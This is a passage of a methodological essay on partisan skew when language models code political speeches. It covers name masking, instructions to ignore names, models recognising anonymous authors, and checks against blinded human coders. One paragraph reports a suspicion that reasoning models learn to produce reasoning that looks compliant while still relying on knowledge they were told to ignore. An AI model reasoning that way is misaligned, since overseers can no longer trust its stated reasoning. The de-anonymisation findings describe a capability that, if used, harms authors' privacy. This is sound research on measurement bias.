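Reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in about 71% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in about 51%. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1 because the two studies measured different things. The Olympics question has a definite answer that a model can work out from the four-year cycle, whereas a forecast is a probability, which leaked knowledge can shift slightly without making it obviously wrong. Populism scores are more like forecasts, because a reader can't tell from a score of 1.4 that it should have been 1.2.

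### Why the instruction may fail

When a researcher tells a language model to ignore a name, the name stays in the prompt, and the model still calculates its answer from the whole prompt. The experiments show that the answer can still depend on the name. The researchers offer several explanations for why the instruction does not cancel that dependence, but these are conjectures.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers point to the associations that models learn for party names in training. If a far-right party's name often appears near words about discrimination, the name may push the model towards a negative reading. They say they cannot tell how far this explains their results.

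Christian and Mazor see the problem as one of self-prediction, because to ignore a name properly, a model has to know what it would have answered without the name. People are bad at this too. When they know how an event turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was, even if they try to discount what they know.

Training may also play a part. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* suggests that models may have seen few examples of this kind of instruction. Li and colleagues suspect that training rewards reasoning models both for correct answers and for reasoning that appears to follow the rules, so they learn to produce reasoning that looks compliant but still leads to the answer they know.

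If models fail to follow these instructions because they lack practice, developers could train them to do so. If the problem is self-prediction, better models may not help, because a more capable model is also more complicated to predict, as Christian and Mazor argue. Another possible explanation is that mentioning the party in the instruction makes it more prominent. This would fit the larger shifts for the Greens and the SPÖ, but none of these experiments tested it.

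### When to include an instruction

The instruction helped somewhat in several of these tests. It closed nearly half the gap in forecasting and reduced some racial and gender differences. Park and Kim's rewritten prompt made Gemma-2-27B's labels depend much less on the news outlet. An instruction is therefore worth trying when a name has to stay in the text, as the opponents' names do in Iakovlev's study, but removing the name is better when the model does not need it.

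A blinded prompt can still include the instruction "Judge only the words of the speech". In the Austrian experiment, the altered prompts did not significantly change the codes for statements without a party name, which suggests that such an instruction does little harm when the name is removed. A prompt that doesn't mention particular parties, a suspected bias or an average citizen is safer. The prompt should also let the model use background facts in the codebook, because an instruction to use only the speech could discourage it from recognising that "Brussels" means the European Union.

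The exact wording should be part of the test, since the three instructions in Christian and Mazor's experiment had effects of very different sizes. The researcher can score a sample of speeches in four versions, with and without the name and with and without the instruction. The two versions without the name show whether the instruction changes scores for some other reason. The two with the name show how much of the name effect it removes:

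share removed = 1 − (name effect with the instruction ÷ name effect without it)

If a name raises one party's average score by 0.20 without the instruction and by 0.15 with it, the instruction has removed a quarter of the effect. This fraction should be calculated separately for each party, because an instruction that works for only one of them can increase the skew. The fraction is unreliable when the effect without the instruction is close to zero.

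### Models trained without names

A more radical solution is to prevent the model from learning about particular people and parties. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and events in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, but kept numbers and dates. Each name had the same placeholder throughout a document but not across documents, so the model could follow a story without building up knowledge of anyone in it.

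They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text contained names. The models trained without names did little better than chance when answering factual questions from memory, but they outperformed their counterparts when the answer was in a text they had been given. In the largest training run, accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test, was 56.7% without names and 49.8% with them. On FEVER, which tests checking claims against evidence, the F1 scores were 95.1 and 86.0. The models trained without names also declined to answer more often when the evidence was insufficient, which would be useful in a coding task with an "unclear" option.

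These models are not yet a practical choice for coding speeches. The largest has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the models researchers normally use. Cohen and colleagues did not test the models on political coding. They also trained each model further on examples of every task, so a populism study would first need a set of labelled speeches.

The method depends on the same software as ordinary masking, and that software missed 10% to 13% of the names in the training text. Descriptions such as "the 44th President" can also still identify people. The speeches need masking before the model reads them, and the masking would usually treat "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" as two different people, which would be a problem for a study of who attacks whom.

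Even with every name removed, such a model could still learn from ordinary political writing to treat one side's vocabulary as more extreme.

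## What anonymised text still reveals about its speaker

Masking removes names, but a speech contains many other clues to who gave it. If a model works out the speaker or party from those clues (speaker recognition), the speaker's reputation can affect the score as if the name were still there.

### Clues that survive masking

| Clue | Example in a masked speech | What it may identify |
|---|---|---|
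| Memorised passage | A line that newspapers have quoted for years | The person and the occasion |
| Role | "My government has cut unemployment" | The governing party, or its leader if the country and year are known |
| Opponents | "PERSON 1 and his socialist friends" | The speaker's side |
| Policy position | A call to leave the euro | One party or a few |
| Style | Pet phrases, rhythm, punctuation | The person, if the model has seen enough of their writing |

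Famous speeches, one of the four types that Jung and colleagues used to test populism scoring, are the easiest to recognise. A model may have seen such a speech many times in training, along with commentary on it, and masking may do little to stop the model recognising it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes earlier research in which a model often recalled past economic figures almost exactly, despite masking and instructions to respect a cutoff date.

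The other clues reveal more in combination. "My government" could come from any prime minister, but a masked speech that also mentions a Spanish budget and attacks the far right has very few possible speakers.

### How often models can name an author

Current models can often identify who wrote an anonymous text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviewers' identities had never been published, so the model could not have memorised them. It also found the username behind 31% of recent comments on the discussion site Reddit.

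Models identified a text's author far more often when the author was familiar to them. The researchers asked models to rate their familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon correctly attributed 1% to 4% of texts by authors they rated 0, and 58% to 61% of texts by authors they rated 3. Longer texts were also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

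The researchers tested how much a paper's subject alone reveals about who wrote it by asking Opus 5.5 to name two people who worked on the problem addressed in each of 34 recent research papers. The model named a correct author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it had the full text and was asked who wrote it, the figure rose to 76%. Much of the identifying information therefore came from the subject, but not all of it.

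Desai and colleagues did not test political speeches, but a president or party leader has a far larger public record than most conference reviewers, so their results suggest that leaders' speeches would be easy to recognise and those of obscure members of parliament much harder. This difference could itself cause partisan skew. If one party has a famous leader and the other a newcomer, masking may hide only the newcomer's identity.

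### Recognising the party but not the person

A party's reputation can affect the score even when the model cannot identify the individual speaker. Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, showed early on that models could guess the party from very short texts. The test used 500 tweets that American senators had posted in the two months before the 2020 election, half from each party. GPT-4 guessed whether each author was a Democrat or a Republican more accurately than two political scientists did, and more accurately than the combined answers of ten crowd workers per tweet.

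One tweet praised "a friend, a neighbor, a mom" who might soon join the country's highest court, a description with no name for masking software to find. GPT-4 inferred that this was Amy Coney Barrett, Donald Trump's nominee, and correctly identified the speaker as Republican.

A model can also identify the party of politicians who were not in its training data. Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026), in *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, trained BERT, a small, older language model, on speeches by some members of parliament and tested it on speeches by others. The model therefore could not rely on individual speakers' habits, though any party names in the speeches would have helped. For the four largest parties, F1 was about 0.6 on single speeches. When the researchers averaged the predictions across each member's speeches, the model identified the party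 of 88.6% of members, excluding the tenth who had spoken least.

When the model guessed the wrong party, it usually chose a politically similar one. It assigned eight of 16 BZÖ members to the far-right FPÖ, whose former members had founded the BZÖ. A wrong guess like this could still bias a score if both parties have the same reputation.

Pooling a politician's speeches makes the party easier to identify, which is a reason to score each speech in a new conversation rather than put several in the same prompt.

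### The Spanish leaders experiment

An experiment that Yeste and colleagues published in November 2026 shows that scores for masked texts are hard to interpret without a recognition test. They used 1,075 masked posts by Socialist prime minister Pedro Sánchez, centre-right opposition leader Alberto Núñez Feijóo and Santiago Abascal, who leads the far-right party Vox. The posts were about the economy, household costs, immigration and corruption.

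OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b judged the posts in the role of simulated citizens, each with a short biography and a set of moral or cultural values. For each post, 300 citizens chose between support (+1), neutral (0) and reject (−1). Each citizen judged the post four times, once with no author named and once under each of the three leaders' names, regardless of who wrote it. This produced 322,470 complete sets of four judgements.

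Naming Sánchez or Feijóo lowered average support by 0.10, and naming Abascal lowered it by 0.19. Between 65% and 70% of the responses stayed the same. Sánchez's name lowered support more among right-wing citizens (0.13) than left-wing ones (0.05), while Abascal's lowered it more among left-wing citizens (0.29) than right-wing ones (0.07).

Every prompt that named no author included the instruction "do not infer one from style, topic, or outside knowledge", so the experiment cannot show whether the instruction had any effect.

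Many of the posts contained clues to who wrote them. A keyword search found that 46% were implausible under at least one of the three names, for example because the author spoke for the government or attacked it. The share was 31% for Sánchez's posts and about 60% for each opposition leader's. The true figure is higher, because the search missed many other cases. But ruling out one author does not always identify the real one. An attack on the government rules out Sánchez but could come from either opposition leader.

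The table shows average support by the post's real author.

| Real author | Posts | No name | Sánchez's name | Feijóo's name | Abascal's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez | 504 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Feijóo | 360 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Abascal | 211 | −0.35 | −0.56 | −0.51 | −0.52 |

When no name was shown, Abascal's posts scored 0.82 below Sánchez's, a much larger difference than any effect of showing a name. The simulated citizens may have disliked what Abascal wrote, the model may have recognised him and been biased against him, or both.

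Content explains at least part of the gap. Corruption was the subject of 54% of Abascal's posts but 5% of Sánchez's, and anonymised posts on corruption scored much lower than those on the economy or household costs. If every post had received the average score for its topic, Sánchez's would have averaged 0.34 and Abascal's 0.08 (calculated from the published averages). Topic choice would then account for about a third of the gap. This estimate is uncertain because Abascal's own posts helped lower the average for corruption.

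The false-name results also suggest that the model was responding to the posts' content. The scores for Abascal's posts fell to −0.51 under Feijóo's name and −0.56 under Sánchez's, whereas they might have risen if the model had marked the posts down only because it recognised him. However, the model may have recognised Abascal despite the false name, or reacted to the mismatch between the name and the post. Name penalties were generally largest when the keyword search had flagged the name as implausible.

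Yeste and colleagues acknowledge that recognition may have contributed and that they did not test for it. They did check that the model knew the three leaders. It named the right party every time and placed Sánchez, Feijóo and Abascal at 3, 8 and 9 on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). This check shows what the model associates with the names, but not whether it can tell who wrote a masked post. Asking it who wrote each post would have added 1,075 questions to an experiment with nearly 1.3 million judgements.

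These judgements also differ greatly from neutral coding. The prompt asked the model to react as a particular person would, so a simulated left-wing citizen's rejection of a Vox post is not a coding error. The averages depend on which citizens the researchers chose to simulate. A penalty of 0.19 in support therefore cannot be converted into points on a populism scale, and a model following a codebook might react much less to the same names.

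### A partisan direction inside Llama

A model can also contain information about a speaker's party that does not appear in its answers. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked for the party of a tweet's author, the model was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

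Tam then looked at the numbers that the model computes as it reads a tweet. Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 stages, called layers, each of which represents the text as a list of 4,096 numbers. At each layer, Tam trained a probe, a simple classifier that gives every number a weight and adds up the results:

partisan score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆

The x values are the model's numbers for a tweet, and the w values are the weights the probe learned from tweets with known authors. The weights define a direction, with Republican tweets towards one end and Democratic tweets towards the other. At layer 18, the probe separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, so if one tweet is drawn at random from each party, the Republican one has the higher partisan score 94.5% of the time.

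The AUC and the 64.4% measure different things, so the gap between them overstates how much party information the model fails to report. Many tweets contain no political clue, which lowers accuracy when the model has to pick a party. The probe also learned from labelled examples, while the model answered without any. Still, the result suggests that a model can fail to name the party even when the text contains a usable sign of it.

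Tam also showed that changing the model's internal numbers along this direction can affect what it writes. Asked to continue "Medicare for All would", the model called the policy "more equitable and effective" when the numbers were shifted one way and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when they were shifted the other.

Tam did not have the model score any texts, so these results don't show that the direction affects scores for populism or hostility. The direction also combines who is speaking with what they say. When Tam broke it down into smaller components, one of the strongest responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. A model has to detect such attacks to code them. A future experiment could remove the direction while the model scores speeches, but a change in the scores could mean that the model had lost evidence of populism as well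 as information about the speaker's party.

### Testing whether the model recognises the speaker

The simplest test is to ask. After scoring the texts, the researcher gives each masked text to the same model in a separate call, with a prompt such as:

> A politician gave the speech below. Name the speaker and the speaker's party. Give your best answer to both, even if you are unsure, and state your confidence in each from 0% to 100%.

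The model should be asked about the speaker in a separate call, because asking before or during scoring would draw attention to the speaker's identity. The call's settings should match the scoring run's, since extra reasoning can help a model identify people it knows only slightly. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest.

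The question should also ask directly who the speaker is. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.1 identified the author of a quotation when asked but left the name out when the prompt raised authorship only indirectly.

A model's reported confidence helps separate recognition from lucky guesses. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence. Repeating the question also helps, because a model that recognises a speaker should usually give the same answer again.

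The researcher then compares the model's accuracy with what it could achieve without reading the text:

excess recognition = share of correct answers − share correct from the best guess without the text

Always guessing the most common party is often more accurate than guessing at random. In a sample with 100 speeches from Party A, 60 from Party B and 40 from Party C, always answering "Party A" is right 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. A model that is right 62% of the time therefore beats the higher baseline by 12 percentage points. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) used this approach on masked company news. Each question offered four similar companies, but a guess based only on how often each was in the news would have been right 28% of the time, so the study used 28% as its baseline instead of 25%. It concluded that masking names does not hide which company a text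 is about.

Researchers should report accuracy separately for each party, because a model may be biased towards one answer. GPT-4 and the human coders in Törnberg's study all guessed "Democrat" too often. It also helps to sort the answers into three groups: the right person, the wrong person but the right party, and the wrong party. A large second group means the model can detect the party's language or positions even when it can't identify the speaker.

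### Comparing recognised and unrecognised texts

If a model recognises 40% of the speeches, the next question is whether it scores them differently. Suppose it scores 100 masked speeches by Anna Keller, the invented leader of National Renewal, and human coders score the same speeches:

| | Recognised (40) | Not recognised (60) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
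| Human coders' average | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Model minus human | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The difference of 0.5 in the model's scores might look like the effect of Keller's reputation. But the human coders also gave the recognised speeches higher scores, by 0.4. Keller's most populist speeches are probably the most typical of her, which makes them both easier to recognise and higher in populism. The comparison that matters is between the model's errors:

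extra error on recognised texts = (model − human, recognised) − (model − human, unrecognised)

Here it is 0.1, and even that does not prove that recognition raised the scores. Recognised speeches may be longer, more famous or more aggressive, and the model may misjudge such speeches regardless of who gives them. The human coders may also have recognised Keller. Comparing recognised and unrecognised texts cannot establish a causal effect, because recognition was not randomly assigned and depends on the same words that determine the score.

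Even if the extra error is zero, the model may have used party clues equally in texts where it could name the speaker and in texts where it could not.

If the model mistakes a moderate's speech for a radical's, the radical's reputation may influence the score. It is therefore worth comparing errors by the party the model guessed as well as by the speaker's actual party.

Recognition also changes how to interpret a name swap. Adding the true name to a speech that the model had already recognised may change nothing, so the researcher should calculate the name effect separately for unrecognised speeches. If the effect appears only in unrecognised speeches, the unnamed scores for recognised speeches may already include the speaker's reputation, or the unrecognised speeches may be more ambiguous and so more open to influence.

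### Paraphrasing and recent texts

Paraphrasing can weaken the clues from style and memorised passages, but it leaves the speaker's positions and opponents in place. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's identification rate on Reddit comments fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. On private peer reviews, the rates for Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41% to 15%. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it identified 32 before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 after. Paraphrasing therefore helps least with well-known authors, who are the main concern in a study of party leaders.

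Paraphrasing can also damage the evidence, because it may soften a speech's populist tone without changing the argument. Wu and colleagues found that information was lost after masking, and the loss still appeared when a language model paraphrased the transcripts as well.

Paraphrasing is therefore more useful as a check on a sample of speeches than as a way to prepare all of them. The researcher has the model score the masked and paraphrased versions and runs the recognition test on both. Human coders also score both versions, without knowing which is which. If recognition falls sharply and the model's scores for one party change while the human scores stay the same, recognition is a likely cause of the difference. If the human scores change too, the paraphrase has changed the content.

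A model cannot have memorised texts written after its training cutoff, or read what commentators said about them, but it can still recognise the author from earlier work. The stories, papers and Reddit comments in Desai and colleagues' study all appeared after Opus 5.5's release, yet the model identified at least one author of 43% of the papers that were not written by AI. A familiar leader's reputation can therefore still affect how a model codes a new speech.

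Speeches by politicians who entered public life after the model's training cutoff are a better test, because the training data contains little or nothing about them, though the model may still recognise their parties. A researcher could compare the model's errors on newcomers and established politicians from the same party, using speeches from the same debates. If the model overrates only the established politicians, personal reputation becomes a more plausible explanation, though newcomers may also speak differently.

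Recent texts discuss events that are missing from the model's training data. The model in the Spanish experiment had a training cutoff of June 2024 but coded posts from as late as October 2026, so it could misread a reference to a new scandal or coalition. Adding the same short note on recent events to every prompt would reduce this risk without naming the speaker.

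## Checking whether the partisan skew has fallen

Masking party names can remove the name effect but increase the partisan skew. Suppose a model misses the populism in Party A's vocabulary, which lowers its scores for the party's speeches by 0.15, while the party's reputation raises them by 0.15. When the party is named, the two errors cancel and Party A's average is correct. Masking removes only the effect of the reputation, so the average becomes 0.15 too low.

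A change in the gap between parties is just as hard to interpret. If Party A scores 0.40 above Party B when names are shown and 0.25 above it when they are masked, masking changed the scores, but the true gap could be either figure or neither. The researcher needs a human benchmark to find out which is closer.

### Keeping the human coders blind

The human coders whose scores serve as the benchmark should not know who is speaking either. In the Austrian experiment, party names swayed people as well as models, and if the benchmark had the same bias as the model, the model's biased scores would look correct.

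Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, built a blinded benchmark by recruiting 597 people in the United States to place tweets by members of Congress on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). Each person saw the text of 30 tweets, half from each party, with no information about who wrote them. About 20 people rated each tweet, and the researchers averaged their ratings. The equal split is worth copying because a coder who scores everything harshly then affects both parties alike.

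Coders may still recognise a speaker, so they should take the same recognition test as the model after scoring. Le Mens and Gallego asked their participants to describe typical left-wing and right-wing tweets before they started, which may have encouraged them to look for party stereotypes. In a populism study, training coders with the codebook would be better preparation.

The researcher also has to decide which version of the text the coders read. Coders who read the fully masked version lose the same context as the model, which hides any damage from masking, but the names in the original may sway them. A reasonable compromise is to remove only what identifies the speaker and keep the opponents, places and events. The researcher can then give some coders the fully masked version and check whether either party's average changes.

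### Calculating the skew

With human scores, the researcher can calculate the error for each speech (the model's score minus the human score) and then the skew:

skew = mean error for Party A − mean error for Party B

In the invented example below, blinded coders and a model score the same 100 speeches from each party for populism, on a scale from 0 to 2. The coders' averages are 0.80 for Party A and 0.60 for Party B, so the true gap is 0.20.

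| | Party A average | Party B average | Error for A | Error for B | Skew (95% interval) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 1.05 | 0.65 | +0.25 | +0.05 | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.30) | 0.31 |
| Named, with an instruction to ignore the name | 1.00 | 0.65 | +0.20 | +0.05 | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.25) | 0.30 |
| Masked | 0.90 | 0.65 | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.15) | 0.29 |
| Masked, with an instruction to judge only the text | 0.72 | 0.54 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.02 (−0.16 to 0.12) | 0.40 |

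With names, the model doubles the true gap, from 0.20 to 0.40. The instruction helps a little and masking helps more.

Combining masking with the instruction brings the skew closest to zero, but it makes the model's scores for individual speeches much less accurate, perhaps because the model now ignores background facts that it needs. These errors fall almost equally on both parties, so they nearly cancel in the comparison. Masking alone is clearly better for picking out the most populist speeches. Comparing the parties gives no good reason to add the instruction either, because the intervals are too wide to show that a skew of −0.02 is a real improvement on 0.05.

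The intervals come from this formula, where s is the standard deviation of a party's errors and n is its number of speeches:

95% interval = skew ± 1.96 × √(s²/n for Party A + s²/n for Party B)

The standard deviation is 0.35 in the first three rows, giving an interval of ±0.10, and 0.50 in the last, giving ±0.14. Halving an interval requires four times as many speeches. The formula assumes the errors are independent. If all of Party A's speeches come from three leaders, the real uncertainty is larger, and the calculation should treat each leader's speeches as a group.

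The intervals for the named and masked versions overlap, but that does not mean masking made no difference. Both versions use the same speeches, so the researcher can measure the change directly:

change in skew = average change in Party A's scores − average change in Party B's scores

Masking lowered Party A's average score by 0.15 and left Party B's unchanged, so the skew fell by 0.15. If the changes in individual speeches have a standard deviation of 0.20, the confidence interval for this fall is 0.09 to 0.21, which excludes zero. The human scores cancel out of this calculation, so the researcher can run it on every speech in the study. The researcher still needs the benchmark to tell whether the change brought the skew closer to zero.

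An average error across all parties can hide a large skew. In *Speech-Based Measurement of Polarization Using Text-as-Data*, Engström, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) had four models infer Swedish politicians' views on four issues from their speeches, then compared the results with the politicians' own survey answers. They published the mean error for each of eight parties, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows averages of those figures, using the researchers' definitions of the left and right blocs.

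| | All eight parties | Left bloc | Right bloc | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The two models have almost the same overall error, but Mistral's falls mostly on the right. These figures are more useful as an example of the calculation than as a measure of bias, because politicians may say things in parliament that they do not believe. The scale also runs from support for a proposal to opposition, and opposition can be left-wing on one issue and right-wing on another, so a study of bias should calculate the skew for each issue separately.

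### Agreement within each party

A model can agree well with human coders overall just by recognising the party, much as a coder could do well in Jung and colleagues' test by giving each leader a fixed score. If Democrats' tweets average 25 on the left-right scale and Republicans' average 75, with a standard deviation of 15 within each party, giving every tweet its party's average would produce a correlation of 0.86 with the correct scores, even though those scores would not distinguish between tweets from the same party.

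Le Mens and Gallego therefore calculated the correlations separately for each party. They used 899 tweets written after GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model could not have memorised them, but it could still have recognised the author's party. The prompt described each text only as a tweet by a member of Congress.

| | All tweets | Democrats' tweets | Republicans' tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
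| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| BERT, trained to tell the parties apart | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 was clearly responding to differences between tweets from the same party. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this about as well as GPT-4 for Republicans but badly for Democrats, a difference that isn't visible in its overall correlation of 0.76. BERT, which learned only to separate the two parties, did slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo overall.

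Some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's weakness may come from which tweets it scored. The models could skip tweets without political content, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 424 of the Democrats' tweets while GPT-4 scored only 289. A fairer comparison would use only the tweets that both models scored. Correlations within a party also tend to be lower because the texts vary less, and disagreement among the human raters limits them further.

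A researcher needs to calculate the skew as well as the correlations within each party. Adding 20 points to the score of every Republican tweet would create a 20-point skew without changing those correlations. The correlations show whether the model distinguishes between texts from the same party, and the skew shows whether it treats the parties alike.

### How coding errors change conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 coding tasks from social science datasets. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with both the human labels and the models' labels, and treated the human result as correct.

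With GPT-4o's labels, the tests found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues combine these rates into one measure of risk:

risk = (false differences + missed differences + reversed differences) ÷ 2

Dividing by 2 gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The risk was 31% for GPT-4o, the best of the models, and about 50% for the smallest ones.

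The false differences matter most for partisan skew. Completely random labels produced them only 8% of the time, which suggests that many of GPT-4o's false differences came from errors that fell unevenly on the two groups. Some would have come from results close to the threshold for significance, where a few changed labels can alter the conclusion.

Some tasks had a risk of wrong conclusions above 50% despite F1 scores above 0.93. The researchers also found that someone choosing among their models and prompts could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. A researcher who tries several masking rules and instructions could do the same by accident if they keep the version that shows the expected gap.

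Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, found a similar problem in a single dataset. They combined four models with five prompts to judge whether 2,459 YouTube replies gave reasoned arguments, then compared replies to satirical videos with replies to other news videos. Most of the combinations agreed with the human labels about 85% of the time. The human labels showed no significant relationship between satire and reasoned replies, but the labels from every combination showed a positive one. Most of these results differed significantly from the human one.

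Choosing the combination with the best F1 score did not help reduce this bias. Across all the concepts in the study, F1 had no significant relationship with the size of the bias, and for the concept of reasoned argument, combinations with higher F1 scores were further from the human result.

Taking a majority vote across several models may not help either. Stolwijk and colleagues simulated 20 coders who were each right 85% of the time and made independent mistakes. The real models' mistakes overlapped far more than those of the simulated coders. When several models agree on a gap between parties, they may therefore all be making the same error.

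Results from one task may also not apply to another. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on four political coding tasks, and a different model came first on each. Llama 3.1 was among the weakest overall but the best at judging approval in debates between EU governments. Telling a model to act as an expert or to reason step by step helped in some cases and hurt in others. The researchers measured accuracy, not skew, but their results are a good reason to test a blinded prompt on a study's own texts with the model that will code them.

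They recommend finalizing the prompt before the test or, if the researcher revises it during testing, reserving a separate set of human-coded texts for the final measurement. Otherwise the researcher may choose a prompt that happened to have the smallest skew in one sample, and the skew is likely to be larger in the full dataset.

All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models may make fewer errors, but their partisan skew would not necessarily be smaller.

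### Correcting the estimate with human scores

A researcher who knows the average error for each party can subtract it. People score a random sample of each party's speeches, the model scores all of them, and the calculation is:

corrected average = model's average for all the party's speeches − mean error in the human-coded sample

Suppose the example came from a dataset with 5,000 speeches from each party, and the model's averages across the full dataset match those in the sample. When the speeches include names, the corrected averages are 1.05 − 0.25 = 0.80 for Party A and 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60 for Party B. The corrected gap is 0.20, as it should be, even though the model's scores were badly skewed.

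Combining the model's scores with the human ones still gives a more precise average. With 100 human scores and a standard deviation of 0.60 between speeches, the human average alone has an uncertainty of about ±0.12. The corrected average reduces this to about ±0.07, because the model's errors have a standard deviation of only 0.35. If the errors varied more than the speeches, the human scores alone would give a more precise average.

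The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. If people score only the speeches that the model found difficult, the average error will probably be higher than it is for the rest. Design-based supervised learning, one of the methods that Baumann and colleagues tested, can give some texts a higher chance of selection and less weight in the calculation, but every text must have some chance of being selected.

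In tests by Baumann and colleagues, adding human labels to the models' labels without correction still gave false differences in 30% to 38% of cases. A correction method called confidence-driven inference reduced this to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrected estimates are less certain, and the correction methods missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture. On average, the safest approach was to use 1,000 human labels and no model, which reduced the overall risk to about 20%.

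The correction fixes the averages for the groups in the sample, but not the scores of individual speeches. A study of trends needs human scores from each period, since the model's error may change over time. The correction also reproduces any bias the human coders share. Masking is still useful because it can reduce the errors before the correction.

### The television news study

*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* reports that Fox News is further to the right than MSNBC is to the left. On a scale from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative), over 90% of Fox News episodes scored above 60 or below 40, almost all of them above 60. About 55% of MSNBC's episodes scored as liberal. GPT-4o scored 86,131 segments, and only nine fell between 0 and 9, the most liberal band. A smaller model trained on these scores then rated the other 3.4 million segments.

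Strongly liberal segments may be rare on American television. GPT-4o may also require more extreme language for a score near 0 than for one near 100.

An equal error in every station's score would matter here, because the claim is about each station's distance from 50. From 2017 to 2020, Fox News averaged 74.9 and MSNBC 34.3, or 24.9 and 15.7 points from 50. If GPT-4o scored everything 4.6 points too high, the correct averages would be 70.3 and 29.7. Both stations would then be 20.3 points from 50, so the asymmetry would disappear even though the gap between them stayed the same.

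Several checks could help distinguish a real asymmetry from one in the scoring:

| Check | If the asymmetry is real | If the scoring causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded people rate segments from each GPT-4o score band | Their averages match GPT-4o's at both ends | They rate the most liberal segments closer to 0 than GPT-4o does, but agree at the conservative end |
| Mean error for each station | Close to zero everywhere | Above zero for some or all stations |
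| Matched texts with the parties and policies reversed | The two versions are equally far from 50 | The conservative version is further from 50 |
| Station and presenter names removed from the transcripts | The scores barely change | Fox News moves towards 50 or MSNBC moves away from it |

For the matched texts, the size of the problem is:

scoring asymmetry = (score of liberal version + score of conservative version − 100) ÷ 2

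Scores of 25 and 85 would give an asymmetry of 5 points. The hard part is writing equivalent texts, since support for higher taxes and support for lower taxes may not be equally far from the centre. Removing the stations' names tests only whether their reputations affect the scores, so unchanged scores would not rule out other scoring errors.

The researchers already have some of the data for the first two checks. Three trained assistants rated 250 segments, chosen to cover the full range of GPT-4o's scores. The paper reports the overall agreement but not the error for each station, and does not state whether the assistants knew which station a segment came from. The researchers could publish the error for each station, but the estimates would be imprecise because each station has few segments and weighting makes some segments count much more than others.

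The human ratings provide one relevant comparison. The researchers estimated how much different kinds of content affect the score, first with GPT-4o's labels and then with a correction based on the assistants' labels.

| | GPT-4o's labels | Corrected with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Republican views | +17.1 | +21.4 |
| Support for Democratic views | −10.4 | −11.2 |
| Score with none of the eight kinds of content studied | 50.4 | 46.2 |

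Like GPT-4o, the assistants moved the score further for pro-Republican content than for pro-Democratic content, which is evidence that the asymmetry is not unique to GPT-4o. The pro-Republican segments may have been more strongly partisan, or, as the researchers note, the assistants and the model may share a bias.

Based on the last row, GPT-4o may place neutral segments about 4 points too high, which is almost enough to matter in the calculation above. But the human figure has a 95% interval of roughly 42 to 51, so the difference may be due to chance. Pro-Republican content has a larger effect in the human ratings, and this would also push Fox News further from the middle.

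The study's other checks are less informative about this question. Four more models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reproduced the main findings, but different models can make the same errors. GPT-4o agreed with the assistants equally well on segments broadcast before and after its training cutoff. That is good evidence that it hadn't memorised the transcripts, but its training data already reflected the stations' reputations.

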